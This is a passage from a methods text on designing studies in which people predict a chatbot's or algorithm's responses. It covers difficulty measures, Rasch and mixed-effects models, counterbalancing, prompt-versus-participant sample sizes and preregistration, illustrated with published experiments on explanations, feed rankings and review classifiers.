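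Requiring entailment in both directions may still be too strict for a prediction study. "Don't lend it, because the first loan is unpaid" and "Don't lend it, because it could strain the friendship" don't entail each other, so they would go into separate groups. But if participants only have to predict the advice, the two responses are the same. The researcher should therefore group responses by the same rule she uses to score predictions.

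Even with the right groups, entropy can change while the chance of a correct guess stays the same. If the other 6 responses to the loan question all gave the same advice, the entropy would fall to 0.88 bits, and if they gave six different kinds, it would rise to 1.66. In both cases the best prediction is still "no", which is right 70% of the time. For single guesses, the prediction ceiling is a more direct measure of difficulty.

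Neither measure depends on what people believe. A model that always gives the same surprising answer has an entropy of 0 and a ceiling of 1, but every participant may predict a different answer. GPT-4o came close to this in He and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. It rarely cooperated, but participants expected it to cooperate about half the time.

A researcher can measure the difficulty of each prompt by running a pilot study with separate participants and recording the share who predict the response correctly. This share reflects both the variation in the model's responses and people's mistaken beliefs about the model. It is the best single measure of difficulty, but it is noisy. If the true share for a prompt is 60%, an estimate from 20 participants has a standard error of 11 percentage points. The result also applies only to people like those in the pilot, since a prompt that daily users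 find easy may be hard for newcomers. Comparing the share with the ceiling helps explain why a prompt is hard. If 40% of people predict a response correctly and the ceiling is also 40%, the prompt is hard because the model's responses vary, but if the ceiling is 100%, it is hard because most people are wrong about the model.

Asking people to rate how hard a response will be to predict is less work, since nobody has to score anything, but they may instead rate how hard the question is to answer. Asking a language model for the ratings is even less work, but *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) gives little reason to trust them. When models estimated how hard exam questions were for students, the correlation with the real difficulty was 0.34 for GPT-5 and 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. The models' estimates agreed more with each other than with the students' results. Models might be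 better at judging how hard a response is to predict, but a researcher would need evidence of that.

### Giving groups equally hard prompts

The simplest control is to give everyone the same prompts. If two groups predict the same 20 responses from one model, neither group gets an easier test, and the researcher doesn't have to measure difficulty at all. The same idea works for comparing two conditions within one group. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes it as a pair of predictions:

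*ŷ*⁽¹⁾ = *P*(*x*, *y*, *x′*)

*ŷ*⁽²⁾ = *P*(*x*, *y*, *e*, *x′*)

Here *P* is whoever makes the prediction, *x* is the original question, *y* is the model's answer to it, and *x′* is the changed question. The second line adds only *e*, the model's explanation of its original answer, so a gain can't come from easier questions. With human participants, the gain could still come from practice, as in Hase and Bansal's study.

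Repeating prompts doesn't work if participants have already seen the responses. To test whether two weeks with a chatbot makes people better at predicting its responses, a researcher therefore needs two equally hard sets of prompts. One way to create them is to pair prompts that had nearly the same prediction accuracy in a pilot study, then randomly assign one prompt from each pair to each set. Half the participants should get the first set before the two weeks and the second set afterwards, and the other half should get them in the reverse order, so that any remaining difference in difficulty cancels out.

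Stratifying controls difficulty less tightly but needs less precise pilot data. The researcher divides the prompts into levels, such as easy, medium and hard, and puts ten from each level into every set. If the study is already over, she can calculate accuracy within each level and combine the levels with the same weights for both models. In the invented study, weighting easy and hard prompts equally gives (80 + 40)/2 = 60% for each model, so the false difference disappears.

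A study can also match the agents that give the answers, as *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* did with people and AI agents. Even after seeing many results, participants expected the more accurate AI agents to get about 0.6 more questions right out of 12 than equally accurate people, so actual performance can't explain the gap. But two agents that each get 9 of 12 questions right may miss different ones, so equal averages don't make them interchangeable.

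Another option is to draw each participant's prompts at random from a defined pool, as Yakura and colleagues did when they gave each person four of 12 items. One group will sometimes get easier items by luck, but this effect shrinks as the groups grow. Suppose people correctly predict 80% of responses to half of the 12 items and 40% to the other half. Luck in the draw would then typically create a difference of about 1 percentage point between groups of 120 people, and nearly 3 points between groups of 20.

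Random draws make the groups comparable but don't ensure that the pool is representative. Yakura and colleagues chose their 12 items from about 420 candidate survey questions, using criteria such as whether people before 1930 would have understood them. The results describe predictions about those 12 items, and the random draw doesn't justify generalizing them to other moral questions.

### The Rasch model

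When participants see different prompts, a statistical model can separate how good the people are from how hard the prompts are. The simplest is the Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. It comes from educational testing, where students may sit different versions of an exam:

logit *P*(correct) = *θ*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ

The logit of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds. It is 0 at 50%, positive above that and negative below. If the ability *θ*ᵢ of participant *i* equals the difficulty *b*ⱼ of prompt *j*, the participant has a 50% chance of being right.

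If a participant with an ability of 0 correctly predicts the model's responses to 80% of easy prompts and 40% of hard ones, the difficulties of those prompts are −1.39 and 0.41. A participant with an ability of 1 would be right on 92% of the easy prompts and 64% of the hard ones. Her advantage is 1 on the logit scale in both cases, but it is 12 percentage points on easy prompts and 24 on hard ones. An easy test can therefore make two people's abilities look closer than they are.

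The basic statistical model assumes that the same prompts are hard for everyone, which can be false in a prediction study. A participant who knows that the language model refuses to take sides will do well on political questions but gain nothing on cooking questions, and a single ability score can't represent that difference. The basic statistical model also ignores lucky guesses, although someone guessing at random among three options will be right a third of the time, even when they have no idea how the language model will respond.

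*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* applied a related model to people's beliefs. Its 203 participants estimated how many of 12 quiz questions they themselves and another agent had answered correctly. The researchers subtracted a perceived difficulty from a perceived ability and tested whether the two were the same for the participant and the other agent. They judged each version by how well it predicted participants' later estimates, using a log-likelihood on which higher is better:

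| Version | Estimates for other people | Estimates for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Same ability and same difficulties as oneself | −2.69 | −3.36 |
| Different ability, same difficulties | **−2.00** | −2.18 |
| Different ability, different difficulties | −2.13 | **−2.13** |
| Every score equally likely | −2.56 | −2.56 |

The best version for other people used the participant's own sense of which questions were hard, but separate difficulties worked slightly better for AI agents. Participants' ratings of how hard a question is for themselves may therefore not show how hard they think it is for an AI system. However, the study measured beliefs about correct answers and didn't test whether anyone could predict the content of a response.

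### Mixed-effects models

To compare two conditions, researchers can extend the Rasch model with a term for the condition:

logit *P*(correct) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ · condition + *u*ᵢ + *w*ⱼ

This is a mixed-effects model, so called because it mixes fixed effects, which are single numbers for the whole study, with random effects, which vary between people or prompts. The terms are easiest to follow with invented values. Suppose one group reads a guide to the model's behaviour and another doesn't:

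- *β*₀ is the baseline for an average participant without the guide on an average prompt. If it is 0.41, that participant is right 60% of the time.
- *β*₁ is the effect of the guide, since "condition" is 1 for those who read it and 0 for the others. If it is 0.30, the guide multiplies the odds of being right by about 1.35, and the average participant's accuracy rises to 67%.
- *u*ᵢ is the participant effect. A good predictor might have 0.50 and a poor one −0.50.
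- *w*ⱼ is the prompt effect. It is positive for easy prompts and negative for hard ones, the opposite of the Rasch difficulty.

For a good predictor who has read the guide and faces a prompt with an effect of −0.80, the terms add up to 0.41 + 0.30 + 0.50 − 0.80 = 0.41. This gives her a 60% chance of being right, because her skill and the guide exactly offset the difficulty of the prompt.

Researchers assume that the participant effects and the prompt effects each follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and they estimate the width of each distribution. This pulls extreme estimates towards the average, so a prompt isn't treated as impossible just because the only two people who saw it got it wrong. The model also accounts for 20 predictions from one person being less informative than one prediction each from 20 people. For scores that aren't simply right or wrong, such as a rubric score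 or cosine similarity, researchers can use the same terms without the logit.

None of this works unless the groups share some prompts. If one group sees only prompts 1 to 20 and the other only prompts 21 to 40, the data can't show whether the first group is better at predicting or has easier prompts. The software will still produce an estimate, but it will treat the average difference in difficulty between the sets as an effect of the condition. In the invented study of models A and B, the researcher would need either overlapping prompts or a separate measure of which prompts are easy.

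### A study where question type mattered more than explanations

Hong and Roth's study shows how much difficulty can vary within one experiment. They built on *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, which studies what people can infer about a model's other answers from its explanation of one answer. For example, if a model says that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", people will infer that it would also say penguins can fly. In a real case, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because people in Muslim countries rarely eat pork. Anyone relying on that explanation would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly was also hard to get there, but it answered "no".

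The earlier study had language models write new questions related to each explanation. Three annotators then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one. If it did, the researchers compared the implied answer with the model's actual answer:

precision = matching answers / questions with an implied answer

They also measured generality, which is higher when an explanation covers more varied questions. For example, an explanation about all birds covers more varied questions than one about eagles. Generality had almost no correlation with precision, so more general explanations were not reliably more or less accurate.

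Even with written rules, annotators sometimes disagreed about what an explanation implied. For example, one explanation compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans. Some annotators thought it implied an answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?" because it showed that the model compares lifespans. Others thought it didn't because it gave no lifespan for turtles or sharks.

Hong and Roth used the same collection of yes/no questions, StrategyQA, but had people predict each answer twice, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. The researchers chose 50 starting questions and made seven follow-ups for each. Three language models wrote one follow-up each, and the other four came from specific kinds of edits, such as adding background facts or replacing "all" with "some". Participants saw the starting question, GPT-4's answer and the follow-up, and had to guess "yes" or "no" even if they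 had no idea.

The 28 participants were student volunteers, and 18 of them used language models frequently. The table shows how often they were right, with 100 questions behind each percentage. The last column shows how often the answer to the follow-up differed from the original answer. Those rates apparently cover the full sets of questions rather than only the ones participants saw:

| Follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation | Answer changed |
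|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption reversed | 36% | 40% | 53% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | 53% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | 50% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 52% |
| Key term replaced | 76% | 80% | 40% |
| Background facts added | 76% | 82% | 35% |
| "All", "some" and similar words changed | 82% | 84% | 40% |
| **Overall (published)** | **61.4%** | **63.4%** | |

The gap between the hardest and easiest types is 46 points, while explanations raised overall accuracy by only 2 points. With the same people and model, accuracy without explanations would have been 78% in a study that used only the bottom three types and 49% in one that used only the top four. This 29-point difference is larger than the invented one of 24 points.

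Much of the variation seems to come from how often the model changed its answer. People predicted best on the three types where it did so least often, and some participants wrote that they expected the same answer again. That strategy works well when an edit makes little difference, but badly on a question such as whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace bowling pins if someone modified them to the right size, shape and weight. GPT-4 had answered "no" about the unmodified Oscars, explaining that they differ from bowling pins in shape and weight. That explanation didn't directly help participants predict its answer once those differences were gone.

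Explanations were more useful when they contained a rule that also applied to the follow-up question. For example, one participant used a remark about free school lunches for eligible pupils to work out how the model would answer a question about guaranteed lunches. Hong and Roth partly attribute the small overall gain to questions that people could already predict, which left little room for improvement. That can't be the only reason, because accuracy rose by an average of 4 points on the three easiest question types and by less than 1 point on the four hardest, where there was far more room to improve.

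The gain could be due to chance. It comes to about 15 extra correct predictions out of 700, and Hong and Roth give no confidence interval. The 700 predictions come from only 28 people and 50 starting questions, so a mixed-effects model would be the right way to estimate the uncertainty. Practice could also have contributed to the gain, because everyone saw the explanations on the second attempt.

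Participants' confidence ratings would have been a misleading measure of difficulty. They rose from 3.21 to 4.38 in the second phase, so the questions would have seemed much easier, even though participants were barely better at predicting the answers.

### Measuring difficulty and results with the same answers

Researchers sometimes use the results of their main study to sort prompts into easy and hard, then report people's accuracy on each group. Suppose 40 prompts all have a true accuracy of 60%, and 20 people predict each one. By luck alone, the better half will average about 69% and the worse half about 51%, so some prompts will appear much harder than others even though all 40 are equally hard.

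If the participants then read a guide that has no effect and predict the responses again, both halves will average about 60%. The researcher could conclude that the guide improved predictions on hard prompts by 9 points and made them worse on easy prompts by the same amount. Using separate pilot participants prevents this, because their luck doesn't affect the scores in the main study.

The same mistake can also hide a real effect. If two groups see different prompts, and the researcher defines each prompt's difficulty by how well its own group did, the better group's prompts will look easier. Adjusting for difficulty then removes the better group's advantage. Rasch and mixed-effects models also estimate difficulty from the main data, but they avoid this problem if people in both groups predicted responses to the same prompts.

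### Leaving out unpredictable prompts

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, the annotators found an implied answer to only 53 to 59% of the yes/no follow-up questions, depending on which model wrote them. The precision of about 80% covers only those questions. If people had guessed the answers to the rest and been right half the time, accuracy over the whole set would have been about 68%.

Hong and Roth allowed the language models they used as judges to decline to guess, and the results show how much the choice can matter. In one comparison, GPT-4.1 attempted 59% of the questions without explanations and 80% with them. Its accuracy rose only from 83% to 87% on the questions it attempted, but from 49% to 69% when declined questions counted as wrong. The explanations mainly led GPT-4.1 to attempt more questions, so they would seem much more helpful in a study that reported only the second measure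 than in one that reported only the first.

Researchers can also remove prompts before the study begins. Yakura and colleagues, for example, required references to be guessable. If one model gives strange reasons more often than another, such a rule removes more of that model's responses and makes the two models look more alike. A study that compares how predictable models are should keep the strange responses, or at least report how many it removed for each model.

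### Assuming that difficulty carries over to another model

Giving both groups the same prompts makes a comparison of people fair, but one model's responses to those prompts may be harder to predict than another's. In the running example, the model's responses to the loan question have an entropy of 1.16 bits. If a second model advised against the loan in all 20 samples, the entropy would be 0. Pilot results for one model therefore can't establish how hard the same prompts are for another.

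*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) compared people and models on code deliberately made hard to read. Models trained to reason step by step tended to struggle on the same questions as people, with average correlations of about 0.24 to 0.30, but models trained mainly for coding or for following instructions showed no significant correlation. If people assume a model will struggle where they do, their predictions will be more accurate for some models than others.

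The mixed-effects model above makes the same assumption, because *w*ⱼ raises or lowers the chance of success equally in both conditions. When the conditions are two models, researchers should add a term that lets the difference between them vary from prompt to prompt:

logit *P*(correct) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ · condition + *u*ᵢ + *w*ⱼ + *v*ⱼ · condition

Here *v*ⱼ is how much more or less switching to the second model helps on prompt *j* than on average. Without it, the analysis will usually overstate how certain it is that the difference would hold for other prompts. In a follow-up analysis of two other similarity measures, Yakura and colleagues gave each item its own baseline and let participants differ in how their scores changed over repeated attempts. They found no reliable sign that the gap between the groups changed across attempts. That analysis suited their question about learning, but an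 analysis of which model is easier to predict would also need *v*ⱼ, especially since Talkie and GPT-5.5 disagree on 10 of the 12 items.

Researchers also have to decide whether to adjust for difficulty at all. The raw score is the right measure for users who want to know which of two chatbots they will be able to predict. A model that always gives the same advice has a real advantage for them, and adjusting for entropy would erase it. The score relative to the ceiling is closer to measuring which model people understand better, because it adjusts for random variation, which nobody can predict.

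## Practice, comparison groups and sample size

Participants can learn about a model during a study, and adjusting for difficulty doesn't account for this. Someone who has just seen the model advise against three loans in a row will probably predict that it will advise against the fourth. Her score then depends partly on what the researcher has shown her.

### Exposure, practice and testing

In a hypothetical study, people predict the responses of a chatbot they have never used. They first predict its responses to 20 prompts without seeing the real ones. In the exposure phase, they read ten other prompts with the model's responses. In the practice phase, they predict ten more responses and see the real one after each prediction. In the test, they predict responses to 20 new prompts without feedback.

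The opening predictions show what people assume about the model before they see it. The practice phase shows how quickly they learn, but its average score is hard to interpret because participants know less at the start than at the end. The test measures what they have learned. It gives no feedback, so their knowledge stays roughly constant and all 20 predictions measure much the same thing.

If participants' accuracy rises from 60% to 70% after they read a model's responses, some of the gain may come from getting used to the task. A control group can make both sets of predictions but read another chatbot's responses in between. If that group goes from 60% to 64%, only the other 6 points of the first group's gain reflect learning about this particular model.

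Allowing several attempts at the same prompt mixes practice with testing. In the experiment with the 1930 model, counting only the best of up to three attempts made high scores much easier to get, because people learned from feedback when to switch sides.

Scoring participants on their best attempt inflates scores even when they get no feedback. If a participant's scores on a ten-point scale vary around 5 with a standard deviation of 1, the best of three attempts averages about 5.8. With a standard deviation of 2, it averages about 6.7, so erratic participants look better than steady ones with the same average. The first attempt should be the main score, and later attempts can show how well people use feedback.

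### Predicting 25 feed algorithms

Popowski and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,250 people that included exposure, practice and a test. Participants predicted how an algorithm would rank political posts from Twitter/X. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of 25 algorithms, about 50 people per algorithm, and told them nothing about how it worked.

Participants first studied a feed of at least 12 posts for a minute or more. Half of the posts came from the top eighth of the algorithm's ranking and half from the bottom eighth. They then answered ten practice questions, each showing one new post from the top and one from the bottom. They chose the post they thought the algorithm would rank higher and learned whether they were right. The test had 30 more pairs without feedback. Participants earned 10 cents for every correct answer beyond 15, the average score from guessing.

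The experiment tested a theory that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it meets three conditions:

- It is available, meaning that its aim comes easily to mind. People readily think of likes when they look at a feed, but not of commas.
- It is compact, meaning that people can grasp its behaviour as a single concept.
- It is aligned, meaning that it applies the concept as the person would.

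According to the theory, the complexity of the computation doesn't matter. Nobody can follow the calculations by which GPT-4o rates a post's writing, but most people recognise good writing. The researchers judged for themselves which conditions each algorithm met. These are seven of the 25:

| The algorithm favours posts with | Available | Compact | Aligned | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
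| Most likes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Highest of all |
| Good writing, as rated by GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 80% or more |
| Good or bad writing, depending on likes | Yes | No | Yes | 60% or less |
| Most first-person pronouns | No | Yes | Yes | 60% or less |
| Mentions of time, as rated by GPT-4o | No | Yes | Yes | Just over 60% |
| Most likes, with some posts randomly swapped | Yes | Yes | No | Just over 60% |
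| A mix of grammatical features, with random swaps | No | No | No | 60% or less |

Average accuracy was 85% for the five algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% for the other 20. The lowest accuracy among the five was 79.6%, and the highest among the other 20 was 61.6%. People predicted the algorithm that counts pronouns much less accurately than the one that rates prose, even though counting pronouns is far simpler.

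Popowski and colleagues' regression accounts for differences between participants but not for differences between algorithms that meet the same conditions, so it probably overstates how certain the result is. A cruder check treats each algorithm as one observation. If the conditions made no difference, the five algorithms that met them all would have a 1 in 53,130 chance of taking the top five places. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, although the researchers chose the algorithms and some are contrived.

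The theory is also partly true by definition, because someone who has identified the right concept and applies it as the algorithm does will almost certainly predict the algorithm correctly. It is more informative that many people could identify the concept within minutes, from examples alone.

### Finding the rule and applying it

After the test, participants described how they thought their algorithm worked, and two researchers rated how well each description matched the real rule. Participants whose description fully matched had predicted 97.5% of the pairs correctly. Those with a strong but incomplete match averaged 90%, and those whose description was completely wrong averaged 55%.

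The 97.5% suggests that a rule is easy to apply once someone has found it, at least when every pair contrasts a post from the top eighth of the ranking with one from the bottom eighth. Pairs from the middle would have been harder.

Finding the rule was the difficult part. Only 133 participants gave a description that matched it strongly or fully. Of these, 125 had one of the five algorithms that met all three conditions, and they make up about half of the roughly 250 people assigned to those algorithms. The paper reports 61%, which is inconsistent with its counts.

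People could also score well with the wrong rule. One participant put the post with fewer words on top and was right 87% of the time, although the algorithm she was predicting used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. In the "most likes" condition, ranking the test posts by views, replies or retweets gave the same order as ranking them by likes. A high score therefore shows that a participant can predict the algorithm on these posts, but their rule may fail on others.

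The experiment didn't collect predictions before exposure, so we can't tell how much participants learned. Among those whose algorithm ignored likes, replies and other measures of engagement, 44% believed that it used them. Anyone who already held that belief in the "most likes" condition would have been right from the start.

### From ranking posts to predicting text

The loan question is somewhat like these feeds. "This model is cautious about money" is a single, familiar idea that most people would apply to a loan in the same way. If the model follows that rule, the theory implies that people could learn to predict its answer from a few examples, however complex the model is.

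The result applies less well to the rest of the response. Someone guessing between two posts has a 50% chance of being right, but a written prediction can be wrong in many ways. Each feed algorithm also did one thing throughout, whereas a chatbot's response may depend on how cautious and polite it tends to be, its system prompt and details of the user's message. The combined effect of these factors is unlikely to have a compact description.

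Most of the feed algorithms also gave each post a fixed place, whereas a chatbot's responses vary from one sample to the next. Randomly swapping posts lowered accuracy on the "most likes" algorithm to just over 60%, and some of that drop was unavoidable because nobody can predict random swaps. The 85% therefore suggests that people can learn a simple regularity in a complex system, but it doesn't estimate how well they would predict a chatbot's text.

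### Letting people question the model

Participants might learn more if they could choose their own examples. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) let people edit a text and watch a model's output change as they typed. They used two models that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. One was a simple model that added up a weight for each word, and the other was based on BERT.

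Each of the 173 participants worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews in about 90 minutes. For every review, they first guessed whether the model would classify it as genuine or fake. They then had up to three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence or change its prediction, without altering the experience it described. During training, some groups also saw an explanation, such as highlighting on the words that had influenced the model. A test review followed every two training reviews, because participants in Hase and Bansal's study had struggled to remember what they had learned when the test came separately at the end.

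Participants made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so they saw the model's output for about 225 different texts. The seven groups still guessed its verdict correctly only 53 to 60% of the time, and no explanation produced a statistically significant improvement. People can tell whether these reviews are genuine about 60% of the time, and the BERT model is right about 90% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, a person's own verdict will match the model's with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, which is the own-answer baseline. The BERT group without explanations scored 57%, so its members may have been judging the reviews for themselves.

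Every group in the study, including the controls, could question the model, so the study doesn't show that questioning is useless. Arora and colleagues also combined guesses on training and test reviews into one accuracy figure, which could hide some improvement over time. Isolating the effect of editing would require a second group that sees the same number of texts and outputs but can't choose them.

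Some participants did learn something that didn't show in their guesses. During training, one group saw highlighted words and lists of the words most typical of each verdict. In the test, without these aids, its members changed the BERT model's verdict on 32% of reviews by editing them, compared with 12% for the group without explanations. Knowing a few words that push the model toward one verdict is enough for editing, but predicting the verdict requires weighing all the words in the review.

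This fits Popowski and colleagues' theory. In one example, the words "My" and "family" pushed the model towards "fake", and few people would think of that or see it as part of a single concept. Arora and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people could predict a property-price model that used two features but not one that used eight. Free experimentation with a chatbot probably helps most when there is a simple pattern to find.

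### The same people or different people

Each participant makes predictions in both conditions in a within-person design, but in only one condition in a between-person design. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, explain why within-person designs can usually detect smaller differences. Someone who is good at predicting models scores higher in both conditions, so her general skill cancels out when the researcher subtracts one score from the other.

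When the same people predict two models, seeing the first can affect their predictions about the second. If participants have just seen model A advise against several loans, they may expect model B to do so too. Researchers usually have half of the participants start with A and half with B, but this removes the problem only if the effect is equally large in both orders. Suppose people without practice would predict each model correctly 60% of the time, but practice with A adds 6 percentage points to their score on B, while practice with B adds 2 points to their score on A. The averages will then be 63% for B and 61% for A, although the models are equally predictable. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing only the scores on the first model each person saw, but then the scores for A and B come from different people.

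Popowski and colleagues had good reason to give each participant only one algorithm. Someone who had worked out that one feed ranked posts by likes would have approached the next feed with that idea in mind.

Some conditions can only be tested in one order. Participants can't unread a guide to the model's behaviour, for example, so they have to make their predictions without it first. A within-person design therefore needs a control group that makes both sets of predictions without the guide. Karny and colleagues included such a group in their study of chatbot traits.

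For other comparisons, researchers can swap two sets of prompts between the conditions, as in the test before and after two weeks with a chatbot. Judd and colleagues call this a counterbalanced design.

### Experienced users and experts

There is little evidence on whether experienced users predict a model better than newcomers. A study by He and colleagues found no link between experience and accuracy, but its participants didn't know which model they were predicting. Experience with a particular chatbot might still help people predict its responses.

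There is also little evidence on experts. Popowski and colleagues argue, but didn't test, that expertise can make an algorithm more compact. For example, a specialist in free-speech law might see a single concept in an algorithm that applies hate-speech law, where other people would see a jumble of rules. It is unclear which expertise would help people predict a chatbot's responses. A doctor knows what good medical advice looks like, but that helps only if the model gives good advice. A machine learning engineer may know why responses vary without knowing what a particular model says about chest pain.

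To test whether using a model helps people predict its responses, researchers can recruit people who have never used it and randomly give half of them two weeks with it. This design is stronger than comparing regular users with newcomers, because researchers can't assign people years of experience and the two groups may differ in other ways. Regular users may be younger, or may use a chatbot because they already agree with its advice, which would raise their scores without any knowledge of the model. Measuring how much better people's predictions match the model's responses than their own answers do would correct for that agreement.

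### How many people and how many prompts

Researchers often put most of their effort into recruiting people, but the number of prompts can matter far more. If *n* people all predict responses to the same *m* prompts, the variance of their average score is approximately:

variance of the mean ≈ σ²participant/*n* + σ²prompt/*m* + σ²residual/(*nm*)

Here σ²participant measures how much people differ in skill, σ²prompt measures how much prompts differ in difficulty, and σ²residual covers all other variation, such as lucky guesses and a participant's special knowledge of one topic. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical distance between the study's average and the average that unlimited people and prompts would give.

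The invented values 0.01, 0.04 and 0.19 add up to 0.24, which is the variance of a right-or-wrong score when 60% of predictions are right (0.6 × 0.4).

| People | Prompts | Total predictions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 800 | 0.101 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 8,000 | 0.100 |
| 200 | 40 | 8,000 | 0.033 |
| 20 | 40 | 800 | 0.042 |

With 200 people and 4 prompts, variation between prompts contributes 0.04/4 = 0.01 to a total variance of about 0.0103. Recruiting 1,800 more people reduces only the remaining 0.0003. A study with 20 people and 40 prompts gives a much more precise estimate than one with 2,000 people and 4 prompts, and it uses a tenth as many predictions.

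The prompt term matters if the researcher wants to draw conclusions about loan questions in general. If she cares only about these four prompts, she can leave it out, and the standard error for 200 people falls to 0.017. Using that figure for the general claim would understate the uncertainty by a factor of six. Judd and colleagues warn that ignoring this kind of variation leads researchers to report effects that may not appear with other items. They cite a survey of one research field in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 items.

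A study can use more prompts without giving each participant more work. The researcher can divide 40 prompts into ten sets of four and give each set to 20 of the 200 people. The variance is then 0.01/200 + 0.04/40 + 0.19/800 ≈ 0.0013, and the standard error is 0.036, almost as low as if everyone predicted all 40 responses. Judd and colleagues recommend this kind of design when each answer takes participants a lot of effort, as a written prediction does.

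### What cancels when conditions share prompts

Comparing two conditions is easier if both use the same prompts. Suppose 200 people read a guide to the model and 200 others don't, and each group predicts responses to four prompts. If the groups get different prompts, the standard error of the difference between them is √(2 × 0.0103) ≈ 0.14. One group may well get easier prompts by luck, which could hide a real difference of 10 points.

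When both groups see the same prompts, a hard prompt lowers both groups' scores, so its average difficulty cancels out of the difference between them. If the researcher scores both groups' predictions against the same recorded response, the effect of chance in which response was recorded also cancels. Variation between prompts in how much the guide helps does not cancel. For example, the guide might explain how the model answers questions about money but contain nothing on medicine.

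Suppose that 0.036 of the prompt variance of 0.04 is common to both conditions and 0.004 is specific to each. The variance of the difference is then:

2 × (0.01/200 + 0.004/4 + 0.19/800) ≈ 0.0026

The standard error is about 0.05, roughly a third of what it was with different prompts. With 40 shared prompts, it falls to about 0.02. That is small enough to detect a difference of 5 or 6 points fairly reliably.

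When the two conditions are different models, using the same prompts in both cancels less of the variation in prompt difficulty, because a prompt that makes one model hard to predict may not do the same for the other. If half of the prompt variance (0.02) is specific to each model, four shared prompts give a standard error of about 0.10 for the difference between conditions. Judd and colleagues show that in many designs, if the number of items stays small, the chance of detecting a real difference levels off below 100%, however many people take part.

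### What to preregister

Preregistration means filing a dated plan before collecting the data, so that readers can check whether the researchers changed their analysis after seeing the results. For a prediction study, the plan should fix at least the following:

- **Prompts:** the full list or the pool, the rule for drawing prompts from it, and any pilot data on their difficulty.
- **References:** the model version and settings, the number of samples, and the rule for choosing the reference responses. The researcher should archive the responses before the first participant starts.
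- **Measure:** the rubric, the exact version of any LLM judge, the baselines, and which attempt counts.
- **Exclusions:** rules that don't depend on how well someone predicted. Arora and colleagues, for example, discarded an edited review if the participant had deleted half of its original words.
- **Main comparison:** one difference between named conditions, with the statistical model and the planned numbers of people and prompts.

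Researchers can preregister a study and still use what they learned from earlier ones. Popowski and colleagues had already preregistered and run two smaller studies before their final experiment. In the first, people were better at predicting one algorithm, based on the ratio of likes to views, than the theory allowed. In the second, accuracy fell when the researchers chose posts that other simple rules ordered differently from the algorithm. They then dropped that algorithm and two others, more than doubled the number of algorithms, and preregistered the final experiment.

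These changes are reasonable, and the paper describes them in an appendix. But the researchers chose the final set of algorithms after seeing one that didn't fit, so the gap between 61.6% and 79.6% may be wider than it would be for algorithms someone else had picked.
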